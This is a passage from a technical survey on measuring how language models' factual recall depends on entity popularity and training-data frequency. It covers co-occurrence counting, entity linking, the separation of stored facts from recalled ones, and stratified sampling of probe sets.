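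If that share were the same for every fact, it wouldn't affect the ranking of facts, but it probably varies. France and Paris appear together for many reasons, whereas a document that mentions an obscure footballer and the village he comes from is quite likely to be about his life.

Counting over shorter passages reduces coincidental matches. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts only sentences that mention both entities. It first reduces words to their dictionary forms, which greatly improves alias matching. But "He was born in Florence" doesn't count as a mention of Dante. Two entities can also appear in the same sentence without the text stating the fact, as T-REx's many wrong matches for "capital" showed.

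Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether counts of single entities could replace counts of pairs. Accuracy rose with the number of documents that mention the question's entity and with the number that mention the answer, each counted separately. But famous entities share documents with many others, so these single counts might predict accuracy only because they correlate with the co-occurrence count. Among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, neither single count correlated with accuracy.

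This is good evidence that a subject's fame does little to help a model recall a fact that the training text hardly mentions, though fame could still help with facts that appear more often. In their retraining experiment, removing the shared documents lowered accuracy, which also suggests that co-occurrence is the count that matters.

### Linked entities against strings

Gottesman and colleagues tested how much better entity linking is than searching for names. They trained LMEnt, a set of small models, only on English Wikipedia, and labelled the entity mentions in all of that text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker for names that editors hadn't linked, and a coreference program, which can work out that "the team" in an article about the quarterback Josh Allen means the Buffalo Bills. Each source gives a confidence score for each possible entity, and a search for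 an entity returns every chunk of text in which at least one of its scores is high enough.

Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At the same rate, labelling the 7.4 trillion tokens that Mozafari and colleagues indexed would take about 28 years.

They compared this search with several string searches for 1,000 entities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. When they retrieved many chunks per entity, the share of correct ones was:

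| Search | Correct chunks |
| --- | --- |
| Entity labels | Over 97% |
| Main name only, matching capitals | 84% |
| Main name and all aliases, ignoring capitals | 27% |

For roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the entities, the entity-based search also found more correct chunks than each string search. String searches that included aliases did worse than those that didn't, so a researcher who has to use strings should normally use only the main name and match its capitalization.

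The advantage over string matching may be smaller on ordinary web pages, because Wikipedia's editors have already linked many mentions by hand. Leaving out coreference made little difference to the results, but this may understate its value, because the judge saw only one chunk at a time and often couldn't confirm who "his" referred to.

Gottesman and colleagues then compared five predictors of accuracy on PopQA: the page views of the subject and of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia chunks that mention the subject, the answer or both. The number of chunks with both was the best predictor for their one-billion-parameter model. The same was true of three other small models, including Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-1B, whose training data go well beyond Wikipedia.

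Some of this advantage could come from guessing. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that when a relation has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" for colours. Common answers appear alongside many subjects, so correct guesses will tend to have high co-occurrence counts. Comparing only triples that share an object would remove this effect.

### How far the measures agree

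Zhang and colleagues compared page views with the number of times an entity's name occurs in a sample of English Wikipedia. Across 35,868 entities, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.34 on a logarithmic scale and 0.35 by rank. Page views had an even weaker rank correlation, 0.24, with the number of triples pointing to an entity.

These figures probably understate how similar the measures are. The sample had 200,000 articles, about 3% of English Wikipedia, so the counts for most entities are small and depend heavily on chance. Zhang and colleagues also left out every entity with a count of zero on any of the three measures. They report that ESPN occurs only once in about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which is hard to believe, so the matching may have failed in places.

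Mozafari and colleagues found a much higher rank correlation, 0.76, between page views and string counts in OLMo's training text. That figure is probably too high. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, but kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Suppose page views put every frequent entity above every rare one, but order the entities within each group at random. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the variance of the ranks is 1/12, and the gap between the two groups contributes 1/16 to the covariance. The rank correlation is then

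$$\rho = \frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

So a measure that only separates very frequent entities from very rare ones would score almost the same as page views. The correlation was 0.41 among the frequent entities and 0.10 among the rare ones. Those figures are low partly because the entities in each group have similar frequencies. The study leaves out the middle 4,600 entities of each type, so it doesn't show how well page views rank ordinary entities.

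Counts from different training corpora correlate much more strongly with one another. Kandpal and colleagues compared the co-occurrence counts for TriviaQA questions in five text collections. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97 among the four larger collections, and between 0.87 and 0.91 between each of these and Wikipedia. This supports using an open corpus as a stand-in for a closed one, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. They scaled up counts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to the size of GPT-3's training data.

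Counts from the five collections may agree less on obscure facts. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and the comparison leaves out questions with none. The same linker processed all five collections, so its mistakes tend to recur in each and make the counts look more alike.

When the training data are closed, the model itself can provide a partial check. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scores an entity $e$ by how probable the model finds its name without any context:

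$$\text{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_L$ are the tokens of the name. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between this score and page views averaged 0.70, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Like a string count, the score belongs to the name, so an obscure film called *Black* may look familiar.

Another option is to ask the model which of two entities is more popular. Mozafari and colleagues found that, among rare entities, their larger model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the training counts, compared with 0.10 for page views. But these scores come from the model under test, so a low score could mean either that the entity is rare in the training text or that the model learned little from the text it had. A study of recall needs to distinguish between these explanations.

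### Which measure to use

If the training data are open, the best measure is how often the subject and object occur together in them. For a few thousand triples, the researcher can use Infini-gram to find passages that contain both names, run an entity linker on those passages instead of the whole corpus, and read a few hundred of them to see how many state the fact. Subjects with ambiguous names need the most checking, and so do counts of zero, which may only mean that the text uses another name.

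If the training data are closed, the researcher can count co-occurrences in a similar open corpus. The ranking of the triples should carry over reasonably well, but the counts won't, because they depend on the size and contents of the corpus. Counts from the open corpus are therefore good enough for dividing triples into broad frequency bands, but not for testing a claim about an absolute number, such as how many co-occurrences a model needs before it represents a relation in a certain way.

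Page views are a useful second measure because their errors mostly have different causes from those of text counts. A result that holds with both measures is less likely to depend on the choice between them. If page views are the only measure available, they should cover several years and stop at the model's training cutoff. Even then, it is safer to use them only to separate well-known entities from obscure ones, not to rank the obscure ones.

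## What is known about recall and training frequency

Two concurrent large-scale studies showed that recall rises with popularity and training frequency. One measured popularity by page views, and the other measured training frequency by co-occurrence counts. Later work confirms the pattern but casts doubt on the usual explanation that obscure facts are missing from the model.

### The two founding studies

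*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA's questions. Eight were open models from the OPT and GPT-Neo families, with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters, and two were later versions of GPT-3. Prompts for the open models included 15 worked examples before each question, but those for GPT-3 included none because the longer prompts would have cost more than $3,000.

For almost every relation, the logarithm of the subject's page views correlated positively with whether the model answered correctly. The correlation tended to be stronger in larger models, from about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model to roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, the better of the two GPT-3 versions.

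A correlation of 0.4 is less weak than it may sound, because a yes-or-no outcome limits how high a correlation can go. If the logarithms of page views followed a bell curve and a model got exactly the most popular 35% of subjects right, the correlation would be only 0.78. Page views are also a rough stand-in for training frequency, which should weaken the correlation further.

The "country" relation was an exception. Accuracy was high at every level of popularity, with no trend in any model, probably because the name of a place or person often reveals the country. Relations whose accuracy correlated weakly with popularity, such as "country" and "sport", tended to have high accuracy. In the larger models, harder relations such as "author" and "director" had strong correlations. So if accuracy doesn't change with popularity, the questions may be easy to guess, and the result is little evidence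 of how the model recalls facts.

Accuracy rose with model size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views, but stayed roughly level for less popular ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo got 15% right with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and davinci-003 got 19%. The researchers concluded that larger models can reliably recall somewhat less popular facts, but that no model of practical size would recall facts far into the long tail.

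Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents in which a question's main entity and its answer appear together. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and grouped them by this count in tenfold bands. They tested GPT-Neo models with up to 20 billion parameters and BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion. BLOOM-176B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% at about 10 documents to above 55% at about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M.

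The two studies have complementary strengths. PopQA uses fixed templates and known relations, so differences in wording can't explain its results, but its only measure of popularity is page views. Kandpal and colleagues used counts from the training text itself, but their questions varied in wording, relation and difficulty.

### Whether frequency causes better recall

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They took questions from Natural Questions that had five annotators and scored one annotator's answer against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the trend for models.

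The comparison is not quite fair, because the annotators could read the relevant text while the models had to answer from memory. When given the right Wikipedia paragraph, GPT-Neo models showed the same trend as the humans. Retrieved text also helped on PopQA, where a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions.

The questions about rare facts are clear and answerable. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that they may even be simpler on average, and that shorter Wikipedia articles make the answers easier to find. Rare facts could still be harder for a model to recall for reasons other than frequency, such as names that break into more tokens.

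The more direct test is to change the training text. Kandpal and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, going through the text once.
2. They drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of co-occurrence counts.
3. They deleted every document in C4 that was relevant to any of those questions, about 30% of the collection.
4. They trained a second model from scratch on what was left and compared the two on the chosen questions.

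The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little because both did badly.

The weakness of this experiment is that the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training would lower accuracy on those questions too. The larger drop on common facts doesn't rule out this explanation either, since the first model had more correct answers to lose there. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have separated the two effects. Still, a slight overall decline seems too small to explain a large drop on common facts, so the experiment is decent evidence that the documents matter.

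Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a narrower test that avoids this problem. They used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers publish the training text in order and saved copies of the model from during training. They looked for ParaRel facts that a model began to get right at a particular point in training and kept getting right afterwards. They then went back to the saved copy before that point, swapped the documents that mentioned both subject and object for unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training. The swap affected at most 4.7% of the documents and left the number of training steps unchanged.

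Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on all other facts barely changed. In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved relevant documents to an earlier stretch of training, and the model learned more of the facts early. Together, these results are good evidence that documents mentioning both entities help a model learn the fact.

They are only part of the cause. Even without those documents, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the relation's most common object. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either entity. Those documents made up 17% to 44% of the text in that stretch.

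This seems to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that counts of single entities don't predict accuracy when the two entities rarely appear together. The model may have learned part of the fact in earlier training, or it may have combined documents that each mention only one of the entities. Nadkarni and colleagues also searched for exact names, so they would not have removed documents that use another name for the subject or object.

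Their experiment covers only the first few thousand training steps, when the models learned most of the ParaRel facts they would learn in the run. The results are therefore more informative about facts that a model learns quickly than about the long tail. The models also chose from a list of candidate answers, which is easier than producing one.

### How far larger models reach into the tail

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its parameter count. A straight line fitted the points closely ($R^2 = 0.98$). By extending the line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction, however, gives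 $10^{15}$ parameters as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy.

The paper doesn't explain the thousandfold difference. It may come from the choice of dataset, since an appendix shows that the required size varies between datasets and model families. Both numbers are extrapolated far beyond the models tested. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, while a quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest and a quintillion more than 5 million times. The human target is also too demanding, because the annotators could read the answer.

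More recent results cover a much wider range of sizes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the year in which an institution opened or for a computer scientist's research field. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The gain was very different from tier to tier:

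| Tier | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (best known) | 7 points |
| 2 | 14 points |
| 3 | 28 points |
| 4 | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 6 | 8 points |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 points |

The gain from larger models is small in tier 1 because small models already get most of those questions right, and small in tiers 6 and 7 because most open models get few of them right. The models tested on PopQA may likewise have been too small to recall facts about obscure subjects, which would explain the flat results there. Gottesman and colleagues tested smaller models and found that going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts whose subject and object appeared together in at least 100 chunks of training text, but made little difference for facts with fewer shared chunks.

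Li's tiers depend on which models get a question right. A question belongs to tier 6, for example, if Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answers it correctly and Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, doesn't. Some of the stepped pattern in the table therefore comes from how Li sorted the questions. The tiers also don't measure training frequency, although Li drew many of the harder questions from entities with few page views or researchers with few citations.

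On tier 6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% when it answered directly and 46.4% when it could generate reasoning first. On tier 7, the best models scored between 22% and 28%, but Li warns that these scores include lucky guesses and about nine questions that are too easy for the tier.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.5's size. Li estimates it at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion, but the estimate comes from the model's score on these same questions, so it would be circular to use it as evidence of how many parameters a given score requires. DeepSeek V4 Pro is better evidence because its size is public. It answers many questions that a model with a trillion parameters missed, and it has hundreds of times fewer than a quadrillion parameters.

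The general shape of Kandpal and colleagues' trend has therefore held up, since accuracy still rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Their figures for the size required now look far too high for many obscure facts, though Li used different questions. The best models still get the most obscure facts wrong most of the time.

The estimate may have gone wrong partly because it varied model size but not the amount of training text. The English part of BLOOM's training data was 490 gigabytes, or very roughly 120 billion tokens. The OLMo training text that Mozafari and colleagues indexed has about 60 times as many. If the number of relevant documents grew in proportion, a fact with 50 in BLOOM's data would have about 3,000 in OLMo's and would no longer count as rare.

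Li's results limit how much this can explain. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain for newer models over older ones of the same size was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But all of those models came out after BLOOM, so the comparison can't show how much the earlier growth in training data helped.

### Open-ended tests of current models

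Braslavski and colleagues tested recall by asking for whatever a model could write about individual rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones. These scores measure the accuracy of whatever the model included, not how many questions about an obscure river it could answer.

Giordano and Razniewski measured both accuracy and completeness. They asked models for all the facts they could give about an entity, and checked these against facts extracted from Wikipedia and web search results. *Coverage* is the share of those reference facts that follow from the model's output. (The paper calls it recall, but it is different from recall in the sense of answering a particular question.) They drew 200 entities from each of three bands of popularity, measured by Wikidata statements:

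| Model | Coverage, under 20 statements | Coverage, 20 to 49 | Coverage, 50 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, coverage rose with popularity, mostly between the middle and top bands. GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changed, with the reference texts supporting between 75% and 79% of its statements in every band. So on this measure, GPT-5.4 mainly left out more of the known facts about less popular entities rather than making more mistakes about them.

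The prompt may have caused some of that difference, because it gave the expected number of facts as 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects but perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. When Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's coverage ranged from about 21% to 27%. A model that follows the prompt will have lower coverage of obscure entities even if it could have listed more facts.

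Models also differ in how often they give no answer. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, a far higher rate than for other kinds of entity. When Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot of reasoning instead of a little, the number of entities it left blank fell from 90 to 15 out of 500, and its coverage rose from 17% to 31%. A model can therefore have low coverage even when it could have recalled more of the facts.

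Llama 4 Scout's coverage was so low in every popularity band that there was little room for a trend, and the differences of about two points could easily be chance. Its flat result therefore doesn't show that popularity makes no difference to what it has learned. It also did much better with a prompt that first asked for a list of relations and then for the objects of each one. Even the entities in the lowest band aren't very obscure, since the band starts at ten statements.

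### Learning, forgetting and overriding facts

Gottesman and colleagues tested their one-billion-parameter LMEnt model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps, rather than only at the end of training. For each interval, they counted the chunks of training text that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then checked which facts the model had started or stopped getting right.

Frequent facts showed larger net gains, as expected. But the model also learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared in only one to ten chunks, and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared in more than a thousand. Forgetting was more common among frequent facts, which makes sense because the model had learned more of them and so had more to forget. Some of the changes are probably lucky or unlucky guesses.

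Factors other than frequency also matter. Among facts with more than ten shared chunks, the ones the model got right had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both entities explicitly, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". When the model learned facts also varied by relation. It learned the most "country" facts in the last fifth of the training run and the most "religion" facts in the fifth before it.

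*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports similar instability when finished models train further on new documents. Entity frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model picked up updated facts. Models learned facts about frequent entities in the first few passes through the text and then lost many of them. They learned little about rare entities at any point.

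Whether something appears on the web steadily or in bursts may also affect when a model learns it. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models trained on web pages from different years to find test questions whose likelihood varied between years. Late in training, other models improved faster on these questions than on the rest, and they finished with scores 7.3 points higher on them. The gap shrank to 1.4 points after allowing for difficulty, and the tests covered science and common sense as well as facts, so this is only weak evidence about knowledge-base triples.

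Facts that a model recalls correctly can also differ in how easily a false statement in the prompt changes the model's answer. Gottesman and colleagues took PopQA questions that their model had answered correctly at some point in training and put a false statement in front of each one. For example, the prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome and then end with "The capital of France is" for the model to complete. They counted how often the model gave the false answer.

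The model adopted the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. It also adopted the false answer more readily when that answer had seldom appeared with the subject, and when the model had switched between getting the fact right and wrong during training.

Even when two facts pass a known-answer filter, changing the prompt can affect a model's recall of them differently. Comparisons of how easily models stop giving correct answers for different kinds of facts therefore need facts with similar co-occurrence counts.

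### Stored facts and retrieved facts

When a model gets an obscure fact wrong, it may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it for that question. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish between these cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by asking about the same fact in several ways.

They took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. One passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with a bassist, and stops just before the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson. The model either continued the passage or answered a question placed after it. The prompt is meant to closely resemble the training text in which the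 fact probably first appeared.

Four questions tested whether the model could retrieve the fact without the passage. Two asked, in different words, who the bassist was, and two reversed the direction, asking which band Paterson had formed with the others.

Each model answered every question eight times. For a question $q$, the score is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. A model counts as having stored a fact if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the passage. It counts as knowing the fact only if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on all four questions without it.

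The researchers asked the four questions with and without *thinking* (reasoning the model generates before it answers). They didn't allow thinking in the storage test, because a model might then work out an answer it hadn't stored. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and check the questions, and tested 13 models on it.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third, and even with thinking they failed on 11% to 12%. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

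Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results without thinking were:

| | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, out of the stored facts | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored and recalled, out of all facts | 59.8% | 84.2% |

The last row is the product of the other two, and the total gap is about 24 points. If Gemini had stored obscure facts as often as popular ones but retrieved them no better, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from retrieval, at least by these definitions. The other top models showed the same pattern.

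Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for obscure facts and 11 points for popular ones. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it hadn't stored. This supports the storage test's distinction between stored and unstored facts but doesn't prove it, because the facts a model fails to store may also be harder to work out.

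GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article, but 74% when the question was reversed. When models could choose from four options, however, reversed questions were no harder, so the models could recognize answers that they often failed to produce.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects.

The first is that a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as stored, but all four to count as known. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single test on an obscure fact and a 96% chance on a popular one, and that the tests are independent. It would then appear to store 99.0% of obscure facts and 99.8% of popular ones, but to know only 66% and 85%. A six-point difference on each test would look like a gap of less than one point in storage and 19 points in recall. In practice, tests of the same fact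 are not independent, so the real distortion should be smaller. The failures also don't disappear under a looser rule, since GPT-5 missed 17% of its stored facts even when the questions ran in the article's direction. But some of the contrast between storage and recall comes from the counting rules.

The passage could also help a model guess. A hundred words about a Scottish band narrow down the possible answers, and a strong model may infer some that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues had a model screen out facts that seemed easy to guess. The smallest Gemma failed on 85% of the remaining facts, which suggests that the passages don't give the answers away. But a larger model can guess much better than a small one. Running the same test on passages about events after the models' training data ends would measure the difference.

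The obscure facts in WikiProfile are also not very obscure. They all come from the openings of English Wikipedia articles, and the researchers wanted facts that models were likely to have stored. They acknowledge this and say the results may not carry over to other sources. In Li's tests, thinking stopped helping on the most obscure tier, as one would expect if the models had not stored many of those facts.

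The older explanation may well have been right about the models it came from. Most of the models in the two founding studies had 20 billion parameters or fewer, and Gemma 3, a much newer model of that size, also fails to store many facts from Wikipedia. For the largest current models, a wrong answer about an obscure entity with a Wikipedia article is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact. To support that claim, a researcher should test the model with the fact's surrounding text and with thinking turned on, and use the same pass mark for storage and recall.

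## Drawing a sample that covers obscure entities

A uniform random draw from a knowledge base contains very few famous entities, and a draw that follows page views contains very few obscure ones. To measure recall of both, a researcher can divide the entities into popularity bands, draw a fixed number from each band, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The steps are:

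1. State the population that the result is meant for, such as all people with an English Wikipedia article and a recorded birthplace, and list every eligible triple from a dated copy of the knowledge base.
2. Choose a measure of popularity or training frequency and save its value for every entity on the list.
3. Cut the whole list into bands, before removing short articles or doubtful triples.
4. Within each relation, draw the same number of entities from each band, then one triple per entity, so that entities with many triples have no advantage.
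5. Check the triples, and record how many fail in each band.
6. Save each triple's sampling probability, which is the number drawn from its band and relation divided by the number available there.

The list of entities should come from a database or a text collection, because language models are poor at writing questions about obscure things. When Li had GPT-5 write questions at set levels of difficulty, about 82% fell in the two easiest of the seven tiers, whatever level was requested.

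### Where to cut the bands

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark of about 18,000 questions from DBpedia (a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia) and databases of films, books and research papers. They ranked the entities by popularity and added up the popularity scores from the top. The head ends where the running total reaches a third of the overall total, the torso ends where it reaches two thirds, and the remaining entities form the tail.

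They illustrate this with twelve entities. A has a popularity of 8, B has 4, C and D have 2 each, and E to L have 1 each, for a total of 24. Here is how that method and three others would divide them:

| Method | Bands |
| --- | --- |
| Thirds of cumulative popularity | A; B to D; E to L |
| Equal counts | A to D; E to H; I to L |
| Logarithmic bins (each covers a doubling) | A; B; C and D; E to L |
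| Bands that grow towards the tail (here 1, 4 and 7 entities) | A; B to E; F to L |

Dividing entities into thirds by cumulative popularity gives each band the same total popularity, which on real data makes the head tiny and the tail enormous. When popularity was measured by user votes, the head contained 767 of the 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb, and the tail contained 99.94%. The DBpedia bands were less extreme, with 1.3% of entities in the head and 83% in the tail, partly because Sun and colleagues measured popularity there by counting triples. They also set the borders separately for each type of entity, so "head" doesn't mean the same level of fame everywhere. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 55% of questions about torso entities correctly in the film domain, but only 16% of those about head entities in the academic domain.

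Dividing entities into popularity bands of equal size guarantees enough entities in every band. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) uses ten such bands, crossed with 13 subject areas, for a bank of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. But the top band mixes celebrities with moderately known people, while the lower bands hardly differ in popularity. Of the hundred PopQA birthplace subjects described earlier, 85 had fewer than a thousand monthly views, so eight of ten equal bands would lie entirely below that level.

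Logarithmic bins are a good fit because recall tends to rise with the logarithm of popularity. Their borders also mark the same popularity levels in every relation. *FActScore* (2023), a test of the biographies that models write, uses five frequency bands, from under 100 to over 100,000. It crosses them with four world regions and draws evenly from the 20 combinations, which leaves only about nine of its 183 people in each. The most popular bins can also have too few entities to sample.

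Giordano and Razniewski divide their entities into three popularity bands, which hold 5%, 33% and 62% of the total. This split is a compromise that leaves enough entities in the head to sample from while keeping the tail from including nearly everything. But the cutoffs come from one filtered set of entities and would give different shares in another.

Some studies use only two groups. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for turning triples into sentences, divides entities at the number of Wikidata statements needed to be in the top 20%, which is assumed to hold 80% of all statements. London and Google are above this threshold, and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is below it. The 80/20 split doesn't hold for every collection. By the rough averages used earlier, the top 38% of Giordano and Razniewski's entities held only about 70% of the statements.

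*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) compared the top 10% of entities by popularity with the bottom 10% and left out the rest. Comparing extremes makes an effect of popularity easier to detect, but it can't show where between the two groups recall falls. The bottom group is also less obscure than it sounds, because every article needed an infobox and at least 15 sentences.

Logarithmic bins are the best default for most probe sets. A researcher who saves the raw popularity values can later merge bins that turn out too small, or regroup the results to compare them with another study.

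### Turning band results into one score

Suppose a population has 10,000 people, and a researcher draws 200 from each of three bands and asks a model for their birthplaces. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Band | People | Share of people | Share of page views | Accuracy | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 500 | 5% | 90% | 80% | 2.8 points |
| Torso | 3,300 | 33% | 8% | 45% | 3.5 points |
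| Tail | 6,200 | 62% | 2% | 15% | 2.5 points |

There are at least three ways to average these accuracies:

- Equal weights give (80 + 45 + 15) / 3, or about 47%.
- Weights by share of people give 0.05 × 80 + 0.33 × 45 + 0.62 × 15, or about 28%.
- Weights by share of page views give 0.90 × 80 + 0.08 × 45 + 0.02 × 15, or about 76%.

The 28% estimates how often the model gives the correct birthplace for a person picked at random from the population. The 76% estimates how often it would answer correctly if users asked about people in proportion to their page views. A researcher can use the 47% to compare models on the same test, but it doesn't describe any particular group of people or questions, and moving the borders would change it.

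The saved sampling probabilities make it possible to compute such averages from the individual answers. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability with which the researcher drew that item. The estimate for the whole population is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

In the example, $\pi_i$ is 200/500 = 0.4 in the head and 200/6,200 ≈ 0.032 in the tail, so each head item stands for 2.5 people and each tail item for 31. To weight by page views, the researcher multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator by that person's views. A few celebrities can then dominate the result, so if the view-weighted average is the main aim, it is better to sample people in proportion to their views.

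Weights can't correct for entities that had no chance of selection. If a rule has removed everyone with a short article, no reweighting will show how the model does on those people.

The standard error of a band's accuracy $p$, from $n$ independent items, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for the tail is $\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85 / 200}$, or about 2.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 20%. For a weighted average, the researcher multiplies each band's standard error by its weight, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. This gives standard errors of 1.7 points for the 47% average, 2.0 for the 28% average and 2.6 for the 76% average.

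A simple random sample of 600 people would estimate the population average slightly more precisely than equal draws from each band, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. But it would contain only about 30 people from the head, so the standard error for that band would be about 7 points. Equal draws are therefore better for comparing bands.

The formula assumes the items are independent. Giordano and Razniewski judged 1,000 statements in each direction for each band, but these came from only 200 entities. If a model does well on one fact about an entity, it will probably do well on others, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives with $n = 1{,}000$.

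Their data also provide a rough check of reweighting. Weighting GPT-5.4's coverage of the known facts in each band by the band's share of entities gives 26.3%, while an equal average of the three bands gives 30.5%. In a separate run on 500 randomly drawn entities, its coverage was 26.4%. For DeepSeek V3.2, reweighting gives 27.3% and the random sample gave 24.6%. The runs were months apart, so exact agreement would be partly luck.

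Weighting popularity bands equally can be meaningful, depending on how the bands are cut. In *Head-to-Tail*, each band holds a third of all popularity, so an equal average of the bands' scores is close to an average weighted by popularity. GPT-4 scored 42% in the film domain by this measure, but would score only about 11% if the bands were weighted by number of entities, because almost every film and film-maker is in the tail. The equal average only approximates the popularity-weighted one because Sun and colleagues sampled evenly within each band, and accuracy can vary with popularity inside a band. Across all domains, GPT-4 correctly answered 46% of the questions about the most popular tenth of the head, compared with 40% for the head as a whole.

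### How RiDiC controls the mix

The rivers, natural disasters and car models that Braslavski and colleagues used to test open-ended recall come from RiDiC, a dataset they built with a program for producing any chosen popularity mix. The program works as follows:

1. A query retrieves every Wikidata entity of one class, such as river.
2. The program keeps those with a Wikipedia article and collects several measures of their popularity.
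3. It divides them into head, torso and tail. For RiDiC, each band accounts for a third of the class's English page views in 2024.
4. It draws a set number from each band, balanced across four world regions where possible.
5. It collects Wikipedia text about each entity, which a second program uses to check what models write.

The target for each class was 100 head, 200 torso and 700 tail entities, but only cars reached it. The head for rivers contained only 81 entities, which accounted for a third of all river views, and the head for disasters contained 20. The researchers included all of these and made up the shortfall from the tail. The final disaster set has 20 head, 92 torso and 888 tail entities. Because it includes every head disaster, the sample is adequate for questions about those 20, but it is too small to support conclusions about famous disasters in general.

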